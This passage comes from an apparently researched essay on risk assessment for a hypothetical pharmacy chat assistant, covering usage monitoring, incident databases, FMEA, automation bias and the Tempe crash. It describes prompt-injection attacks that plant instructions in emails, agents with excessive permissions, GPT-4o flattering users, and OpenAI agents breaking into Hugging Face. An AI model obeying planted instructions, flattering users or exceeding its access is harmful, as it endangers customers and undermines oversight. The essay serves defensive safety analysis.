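Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a particular failure, and that a judge catches 90 per cent of the failures but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations. In a million conversations, the judge would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct, even though it would label about 99 per cent of all conversations correctly.

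Reading all 10,089 flagged conversations at two minutes each would take one person more than eight weeks. If a second judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 failures and about 100 false alarms, which one person could read in a day. Judges built on similar models often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

It is even harder to measure how common the failure is. The judge flags 1.0089 per cent of conversations, about a hundred times the true rate of 0.01 per cent. There is a standard correction:

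> true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the right inputs, this gives (0.010089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001, the true rate. But if the pharmacy believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the answer would be about twelve times the true rate, and if it believed the false-alarm rate was 1.1 per cent, the answer would be negative. The pharmacy would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations by hand to know the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

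Missed failures cause similar trouble. Dubois and colleagues advise reading some of the records that the judge didn't flag. In this example, 10 failures remain among 989,911 unflagged conversations, so reading 1,000 of them at random would almost certainly turn up none. They also suggest a better approach, which is to run a broader judge first and read the conversations it flags. The pharmacy could pull every conversation that mentions two different doses and look for missed failures there.

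The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the 0.076 per cent figure. Sharma and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human's on a four-level scale. But a judge that wrongly rated 1 conversation in 1,000 as severe would produce a higher figure even if no severe cases existed. Their screening step probably removes many false alarms, but it also misses about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The figure is good evidence that severe cases are rare, though its second significant digit is unreliable.

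A few clear examples are enough to show a scenario writer that a chain of events can begin, even if nobody knows how often it does.

### What the records leave out

Usage records contain only what people did with the system. A pharmacy customer who doesn't trust the chat assistant calls the pharmacy instead, and one whose screen reader can't handle the chat window may go elsewhere. If the pharmacy later closes its phone line, these customers will bring the assistant requests missing from its records.

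Most harm also happens after the conversation ends. The customer who fainted on the stairs is unlikely to report it to the assistant. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. They treat their figures for actual harm as a probable lower limit, because many people never come back to describe what happened.

The general usage figures in Tamkin and colleagues' paper exclude business customers and anyone who connects to the model through their own software. A pharmacy that builds its assistant on Claude would therefore find none of its own customers in those figures, and has to keep and study its own logs. Sheahan also left some people out, using only conversations from those whose settings allowed it.

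New features have no usage records. If the pharmacy lets customers send photographs of prescriptions, its old conversations can't show what people will photograph. After Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, it ran Clio on the new conversations because it recognised that it couldn't anticipate every way the feature might fail. Developers can also replay old conversations with a new model before release, but this tests the model only on old requests. Finding no sign of a failure in the records proves little. Clio can't show that a behaviour is absent, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, and it will miss a single extreme case because it reports only patterns across many conversations.

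### Listening to what people say in public

Public forums fill some of these gaps because people use them to describe what happened after they closed the chat. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, covering December 2022 to November 2025. They used software that finds recurring themes without a preset list, and had a language model name the themes and label the posts. They then compared changes in each theme's share of posts with the dates of OpenAI's releases.

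The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7 per cent in January 2023 to 3.0 per cent in November 2025. The share about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6 per cent to a peak of 3.8 per cent in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the model caused these changes, since OpenAI introduced other features around the same time.

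They also tested whether someone could have noticed the change as it happened. Their method checks new posts every day and raises an alert when a theme has clearly grown by more than 5 per cent over its earlier level. Its statistical test keeps the chance of a false alert below a set limit, however often anyone checks. When they ran it on the old posts, it raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024. GPT-4o's behaviour became a public issue about six months later, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users.

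The six months need some qualification because a few news outlets were already writing about chatbots as therapists. Dai and colleagues point this out, citing a Washington Post article from 25 October 2024, four days before the alert. OpenAI had also discussed emotional reliance in its report on GPT-4o that August. The alert would have added evidence that this use was growing, at a time when most press coverage consisted of personal stories.

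The researchers also knew which theme to watch. An alert about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at around the same time as the therapy alert, and it isn't clear that anyone would have found it worrying. When the researchers used themes learned only from the forum's first 16 weeks, the method produced no therapy alert. The method can show that something is changing, but a person still has to recognise the change as the start of a harm.

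Even so, the forum contained information that usage figures did not, because how often people use a system for something is a poor guide to how much they will mind losing it. In September 2025, OpenAI's economists reported that only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet Dai and colleagues found that at least 30.5 per cent of the complaints on the forum in the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August involved emotional engagement.

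*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) extends the approach to 1,000 Reddit forums. It filters 5.7 million posts down to 575,000 about harms from AI, and builds a list of harms from users' descriptions to find ones that expert lists had overlooked. But Reddit's users tend to be young, male and well educated, and few will ever mention a particular pharmacy. Online reviews and the pharmacy's own complaints file would serve the same purpose.

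### The privacy objection

Unlike people who post on Reddit, people who tell an assistant about their illness have not chosen to publish what they wrote. They may object to a company searching it, even if a machine does the reading. Clio's protections depend largely on language models following instructions to leave out private details, so they have no mathematical guarantee.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that these protections can fail. They ran their own copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with real public ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the person's illness from the summaries in up to 65 per cent of cases. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. The attack succeeded less often when Clio processed more conversations.

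Annamalai and colleagues reported their attack to Anthropic, which commented on how feasible it would be, acknowledged the general risk, and described plans for better filtering and tighter access. In spring 2026, Anthropic also let Stanford, Oxford and METR use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to run their own studies on Claude usage data. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations, after Anthropic staff had checked every group description by hand. The company also commissioned a privacy audit, in which testers failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker like theirs, and that wider access and published summaries give more people the means and a motive to try such an attack.

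*Urania* (2025) uses a stricter approach called differential privacy. It sets a mathematical limit on how much the published results can depend on any one person's data, usually by adding random noise. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions. The noise also makes failures harder to find, because it obscures small groups of records the most, and a new kind of failure usually appears in only a few records at first.

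Tamkin and colleagues defend Clio mainly by arguing that a company can't find the harms it failed to predict unless it looks for them. The pharmacy has a similar problem. Its pharmacists already see health records and must keep them confidential, but if it sends customers' conversations to another company's model for judging, it discloses them to that company. Unless it controls this disclosure carefully, the search for failures could cause the loss of privacy that the pharmacy listed as an outcome to avoid.

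## How do known technical weaknesses become scenarios?

Usage records often show what the pharmacy's AI assistant did wrong but seldom why, so the pharmacy's analysts have to look for the cause in what others have learned about the technology. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), Microsoft's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, advises developers to ask whether each known kind of failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. The conditions the pharmacy identifies this way make up most of a scenario.

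### Weaknesses to start from

Language models sometimes make false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* listed a case in September 2026 in which software that transcribes medical appointments reportedly made a false entry in an Australian patient's record saying that she used psychedelic mushrooms. An AI pharmacy assistant that relied on such a record could refuse her a painkiller.

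Models also become less reliable when an input is unlike those their developers prepared them for. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that a driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in bad weather. For the pharmacy, the unfamiliar input might be a clinic letter that a customer photographed at an angle.

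The double dose came from the weakness behind *prompt injection*, in which a system reads text in an email or web page and wrongly treats it as an instruction. Security practitioners have ranked prompt injection the biggest risk for three years running in a ranking from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

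A system can also meet its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how Starbucks used software to match shifts to predicted customer traffic, which left workers with constantly changing hours. If the pharmacy trained its assistant to close conversations quickly, the assistant might close some before the customer had ordered anything.

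The harm a technical weakness can do depends partly on the system's permissions. OWASP calls giving a model too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy "excessive agency", a risk that rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 ranking. A planted instruction can do little through an assistant that sees only one customer's file, but it could expose every customer's medicines if the assistant can search all the files.

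Finally, the people who install a system may configure its environment badly. OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, came out in January 2026. Microsoft reports that within a week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking credentials. At the pharmacy, someone might connect a test copy of the assistant to the live order system and accidentally ship real tablets to made-up customers.

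### Where analysts can look them up

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses, mainly from the press, and its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Hoffmann notes that because the database relies on journalists, it overrepresents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. One entry added that month linked to a local news story from 2022, so a sudden rise in entries doesn't necessarily mean that incidents have become more frequent.

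The database also records harms better than causes. Airlines have long had to report incidents, and their reports include an analysis, but people who study AI incidents mostly work from whatever became public. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), experts labelled the goals, methods and technical failures behind 41 incidents. They could mark only 49 per cent of the labels as "known" and marked the rest as "potential".

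The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also draws on the news, but it uses language models to sort the reports. Its "hazards" are events that could plausibly lead to harm, so they include near misses. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD gives two figures for how many of these it keeps, about 10 and about 30. The monitor is likely to record an article published more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it can count a long-running story more than once.

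Trends in these counts are hard to interpret for another reason. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk on the OECD's data, reported that the number of incidents is rising but their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable. Harm may be growing in step with the use of AI, or journalists may be writing more about AI.

MITRE ATLAS (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as getting into a system or stealing data. It labels each technique "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", according to the evidence for it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) explains that a "Feasible" technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Analysts can filter techniques by these labels, and MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham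 and Dotter, 2026). The companies that helped with its recent additions were mostly large, including banks and security firms, so the catalogue probably misses attacks that small businesses suffered but never investigated. It also leaves out accidents, so the pharmacy would find prompt injection there, but not a customer who forwards an old email in good faith.

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) separates security failures, such as an attacker changing what an agent is trying to do, from safety failures, such as an agent serving some users worse than others. Microsoft's red team started from tests of the company's own agents, then consulted colleagues and outside practitioners. Much of that first version was prediction. A year of attacks on deployed agents confirmed some predictions, refuted others and revealed failures that the team hadn't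 anticipated, and the 2026 update added seven categories. In one of them, an attacker uses images or text that look harmless to a person to mislead an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. The method favours failures that a determined attacker can cause, which may differ from those that occur in ordinary use.

OWASP's separate list for agents has ten categories, including hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and failures that cascade from one automated process to the next. The announcement of the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), cites a named case for six of the ten. The other four include cascading failures and insecure communication between agents.

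Lists like this depend on what experts worry about. For its companion list, which covers language-model applications generally, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared the experts' ranking with real incidents. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection, which the experts ranked first, wouldn't have made the top ten by incident count alone.

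OWASP attributes the low number of reported injection incidents to companies' strong defenses, which let few successful attacks reach a public database. That could be right, but the same argument could defend any expert opinion that the incidents failed to support. Microsoft offers better evidence that injection is a serious risk. Its testers found that planting instructions in outside content was their most reliable way into an agent. Incident counts may also be low because outsiders see the leaked data but not the email that caused the leak, which fits Pittaras and McGregor's findings about causes. An analyst at the pharmacy should keep injection near the top of the list.

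### What past incidents teach

AI can cause harm without a fault or an attacker, which catalogues of weaknesses can obscure. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and found six ways in which AI leads to harm. People cause some of this harm intentionally, by building systems to do harm, misusing ordinary ones, or attacking them. The rest comes from errors by the AI, from people who fail to catch those errors, or from what Hoffmann calls *integration harm*, in which a working system has bad effects in the setting where it is deployed.

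Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents. AI errors, including malfunctions and bias, contributed to 89 of them, more than any other cause. In 48 others, the public record did not show whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. These counts reflect what the press reports, and Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is underrepresented because it is less spectacular.

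One of the errors occurred in Arkansas, where an algorithm decided how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The pharmacy could turn this case into a scenario in which the assistant miscalculates how many tablets patients with one condition need, and staff treat each complaint as a separate misunderstanding.

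NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, is even closer to the pharmacy's business. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions, but many US states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the tool before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore rely heavily on the score, and some people in chronic pain struggle to get medicine they need. If the pharmacy's assistant displayed a similar warning beside a legitimate order, a pharmacist might refuse it because approval would be harder to justify later. Such a wrongful refusal is one of the losses on the pharmacy's list.

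Past incidents are a weaker guide to the harm that new abilities could cause. In October 2025, Hoffmann concluded that the risk of harm had so far depended only weakly on how capable a model was, since many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which a system of that kind could not have done. Software can help find past incidents involving products similar to a new one, but it will miss kinds of failure that have not happened yet.

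### An FMEA of the email reader

Once it knows the weaknesses, the pharmacy can use FMEA to examine the assistant one component at a time. For the part that reads customers' emails, for example, the team first writes down its function, which is to pass on what medicine the customer wants, at what dose, and who specified that dose. The team then lists the ways the component could fail to do this. For each one it adds a cause, usually a known weakness, and an effect.

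It also gives three scores from 1 to 10. *Severity* is how bad the effect would be, and *occurrence* is how often the failure happens. *Detection* is how hard the failure is to catch, from 1 if someone will almost certainly catch it before it does harm to 10 if almost nobody will. Many teams multiply the three scores and start with the failure that has the highest product. All the scores here are invented.

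| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on an old dose as the current one | The model confuses material with instructions | A customer takes an overdose | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| Obeys an instruction that a stranger planted | The same confusion, plus access to every customer's file | The stranger learns what someone takes | 8 | 2 | 8 | 128 |
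| Misreads the strength in a photographed letter | The photograph is unlike the letters used in testing | A customer gets the wrong tablets | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 |
| Asks for a letter that the customer already attached | A wrong setting removes large attachments | The customer has to send it again | 3 | 9 | 5 | 135 |

In the first and last rows, the missing attachment scores 135 and the overdose scores 126, so the pharmacy would fix the nuisance first. Multiplying the scores assumes that a severity of 9 is three times as bad as a severity of 3, but a broken hip isn't equivalent to three annoying emails. The scores only rank failures and don't measure how much worse one is than another. The result is also fragile, because if one analyst scored the occurrence of the missing attachment as 8 instead of 9, its product would fall to 120 and it would rank below the overdose.

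A sensible team would first examine every row with a severity of 8 or more, whatever the product of its scores. It would still fix the attachment setting, which might take five minutes.

The first three columns are the more useful result. Each row describes a short scenario and leaves out only the use that would start it and the people who might stop it. The first two rows share a cause, so one change to how the assistant handles quoted text might help with both.

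### Harm when every part works

Khlaaf argues that FMEA is unsuitable for assessing the safety of AI systems. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a design flaw causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The occurrence score for the old dose is therefore much less stable than a failure rate for a valve. If the failure comes from the way one clinic quotes earlier messages, the score could be out of date as soon as a larger clinic adopts the same format. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because, as Khlaaf puts it, a model's design determines how it learns, "but not what it will learn".

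FMEA also concentrates on defective components, so it can miss harm from a system that works as intended. Chicago's police installed ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. Hoffmann cites an evaluation which found that it sent officers out about 70 times a day, and that they then responded more slowly to emergency calls. An FMEA of the microphones would have covered missed gunshots and perhaps fireworks mistaken for gunfire, but probably not the delays that a working detector could cause by keeping officers too busy. The pharmacy's email reader could likewise be so quick and accurate that it produced more drafts than a pharmacist could check properly.

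Khlaaf's objection doesn't rule out the table above, since Khlaaf writes in the same paper that FMEA is meant for finding defects in components, as part of a wider assessment. The email reader suits FMEA because the team can state its function in a sentence and say what would count as failure, which nobody could do for "help customers". Khlaaf recommends that teams also define the conditions a system is designed for. The pharmacy might specify typed emails in English about the customer's own medicines, and then ask what happens when someone sends anything else.

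There is some evidence that FMEA can also generate scenarios for larger systems. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* came from an FMEA of existing and expected agents, which identified new kinds of failure, especially where several agents work together. This doesn't make FMEA's scores any more reliable. To find the overloaded pharmacist, the team would have to analyse the whole system, including the people who work in it.

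## How do known human weaknesses become scenarios?

The pharmacist with too many drafts to check is one of several people whose ordinary habits could help cause a loss. These people fall into three groups by role. *Users* are the customers who talk to the assistant. *Supervisors*, such as the pharmacist, check or approve what it does. The *organisation* builds and runs it, and includes the managers who set deadlines and decide what to test. Researchers have measured some weaknesses in each group, and accident investigators have found others, so analysts can build scenarios from them just as they do from a model's known flaws.

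### Clinicians who get wrong advice

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors that result from it. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the pharmacist approves the double dose. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. The pharmacist might miss a dangerous combination of medicines because the assistant raised no warning. Omissions are easy to leave out of a scenario because there is no wrong draft to look at.

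Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent on average, and the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent.

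That gap probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because it averages six cases, only three of which contained errors. But the trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by having 46 physicians answer each dermatology question alone before they saw an AI system's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for the AI in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small,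 and the researchers didn't control which answers would look well supported.

The result matters to the pharmacy because an obvious remedy for the double dose is to show the pharmacist the sentence the draft came from. A doctor did write that sentence, "increase to two tablets a day", so it would seem to support the wrong dose unless the screen also showed its date and the later message that withdrew it.

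An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is closer to the pharmacist's working day because it began with a run of correct suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

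Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or about 7 per cent, but the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. In the trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in only 12 of 5,264 observations. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so pathologists adopted a harmful error in about a tenth of the cases where it was wrong.

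A scenario writer needs to know how often the pharmacist will approve a wrong draft. The studies suggest rates from about one in ten to well over half. That range is too wide to pick a number from, so the pharmacy would have to measure its own rate.

### Approval by habit

Coding agents provide the best field data on approval because they may ask a programmer for permission many times in one task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight and may instead step in when something looks wrong.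 That can work for a programmer who is watching and can undo a change, but not for a pharmacist once a parcel has shipped.

Users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to a figure cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't prove that users are careless, since careful users would also approve 93 per cent if that many requests were harmless. The paper's survey is more informative. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered its questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. The last figure is probably too low, because respondents had to notice the change in themselves and admit it.

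Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. They found that 64 per cent often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61 per cent even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. A pharmacist who counts tablets carefully may likewise be quick to approve drafts.

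Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The pharmacy shouldn't expect much from a reminder to stay alert, though it would be odd to conclude that warnings make people careless.

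Improving the assistant can make the habit worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 draft in 2,000 has a wrong dose and a pharmacist checks 200 drafts a day. She sees a wrong draft about every ten working days and catches 90 per cent of them, so 1 order in 20,000 goes out wrong. The developers then cut the assistant's error rate to 1 in 20,000. She now sees a wrong draft about every 100 working days and catches only 50 per cent of them, so 1 order in 40,000 goes out wrong. The assistant's error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, but the rate of wrong orders has only halved.

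### Users who misunderstand, rely or despair

People often overestimate what a system can do. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) describes an experiment in which a robot was supposed to lead 42 people out of a building in a simulated fire. The robot got lost and passed obvious exits, but 37 of the people kept following it.

A chat window encourages similar mistakes because it looks like a conversation with a person. A pharmacy customer might assume that a pharmacist is reading her messages as she types. If she writes at midnight that her lips have swollen since she took her new tablets, she might wait for an answer instead of calling an ambulance. This could happen even if the assistant had handled every earlier order correctly.

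Some users come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, and others turn to it in a crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes estimates of both. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025). If 0.15 per cent of 800 million users express suicidal thoughts, that is 1.2 million people a week.

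| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The rows can't be added up because one person can show several signs. OpenAI warns that rates this low depend heavily on how it measures them, including how many false alarms it counts. The rates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. They date from October 2025, and both the models and the number of users have changed since then.

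If the same rate applied to a pharmacy with 20,000 customers a week (an invented figure), about 30 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. People use a pharmacy's assistant for different reasons, so the true number could be far lower. But the pharmacy supplies medicines that are dangerous in overdose, so it needs a scenario for such customers even if it expects only one a year.

People who could help someone at risk of suicide may not know about the risk. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the death of a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Software can miss the signs too, because they may be spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation, as OpenAI acknowledges. In the pharmacy's scenario, a customer tells the assistant over several nights that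 she can't sleep and sees no point in anything. She then asks for an early repeat of a medicine that is dangerous in overdose, and the pharmacist sees only the repeat order.

### Organisations under pressure

Rismani and colleagues apply STPA to a company's process as well as to its product. They look for people who make decisions without the feedback they need or misunderstand what they control. At the pharmacy, staff who handle complaints may know that several customers received the wrong dose, while the developers see only conversations that ended politely. Even when information reaches the right people, there may be too much of it. A tiny group at OpenAI that reads disturbing ChatGPT conversations can't keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

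People under schedule pressure seldom decide to be unsafe. The pharmacy's managers might promise an insurer that the assistant will be ready on 1 March, then move the trial of the approval screen to April when development runs late. Each step seems reasonable to them. Time pressure also affects the people who do the checking. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts under time pressure gave in to wrong advice about as often as they did without it, but their errors were larger.

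The postponed trial would leave the pharmacy relying on an untested safeguard. Something similar can happen at a large developer. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and in October OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. On new tests reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August version scored 0.273 out of 1 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, while the October version scored 0.926 and 0.976. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the August model did much better in ordinary use. Still, users had relied on it for two months before OpenAI published those scores.

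Safeguards outside the model also need testing. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on alerts that parents should have received about a child at risk but didn't.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test vehicle driving itself, with one human operator at the wheel, struck and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

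The vehicle detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software labelled her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it didn't predict that she would walk into its path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to handle pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent, but delayed braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden braking, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

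The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked back at the road about a second before the impact. Uber's rules forbade using a phone while driving. The company could check recordings of its operators but rarely did, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency.

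An analyst could have written this scenario beforehand. Everyone knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks, and researchers had known for decades that people watching reliable automation stop paying attention. Uber's engineers could have checked how their software responded to a pedestrian in the middle of a road. The analyst wouldn't have needed to predict that the operator would be using a phone, because daydreaming would have had the same effect.

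### Conditions instead of blame

A scenario in which "the operator is careless" gives a designer nothing to work on. It is more useful to describe the circumstances in which an ordinary, competent person would probably make the mistake. The pharmacy might rewrite three of its drafts like this:

| Written as blame | Written as a condition | What the pharmacy could change |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist didn't check | The pharmacist has approved 200 correct drafts in a row, 40 more are waiting, and the screen shows the new dose without the old one | Show both doses and limit the queue |
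| The customer should have called an ambulance | The customer believes that a pharmacist reads the chat as she types | State in the chat who reads messages and when |
| Managers cut corners | A contract fixes the launch date, and the trial of the approval screen comes a month later | Make the launch depend on the trial |

Testers can check whether conditions like these hold. The figure of 200 doesn't come from any study, and the pharmacy should look for a better one in its own records. If its pharmacists spend 40 seconds on a draft early in the morning but 6 seconds after a long run of correct drafts, the scenario should include such a run. Testers also need to recreate the condition, because a pharmacist who checks five drafts in a quiet room, knowing that some are wrong, will probably do much better than she does on a busy afternoon.

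### Does "human error" excuse poor design?

Critics of the term "human error" worry that it shifts blame from a system's designers to the person who used it last. The aftermath of the Tempe crash gives this worry some support. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Approval prompts for coding agents show how design can lead to human error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, people had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

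Better design can also reduce the error. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, in which ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal that combined ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because other models can often spot planted errors but may share ChatGPT's own.

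The critics are right about blame, but a redesign may not help. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow, which should have spared them constant prompts. Those rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. The pharmacy would therefore have to test a new approval screen as carefully as the old one.

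If scenarios left out human weaknesses, poor design would be harder to see, because the pharmacist would always catch the mistake in them. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a clinician who is present provides meaningful oversight only if they also have the knowledge to judge the output, the time and attention to do so, the authority to overrule it, and a real chance to step in. If the pharmacist has six seconds to review a draft and can't see the old dose, the analysts should treat the draft as unchecked, even though she approved it.

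## How is a scenario traced from first cause to harm?

The double dose happens only if a model misreads an email, a screen leaves out the previous dose and a pharmacist is in a hurry. An FMEA would list these on separate rows. STPA is used to work out how they combine, and it assumes that an accident can happen even when no part has failed.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived, although neither the device nor the ferries had malfunctioned.

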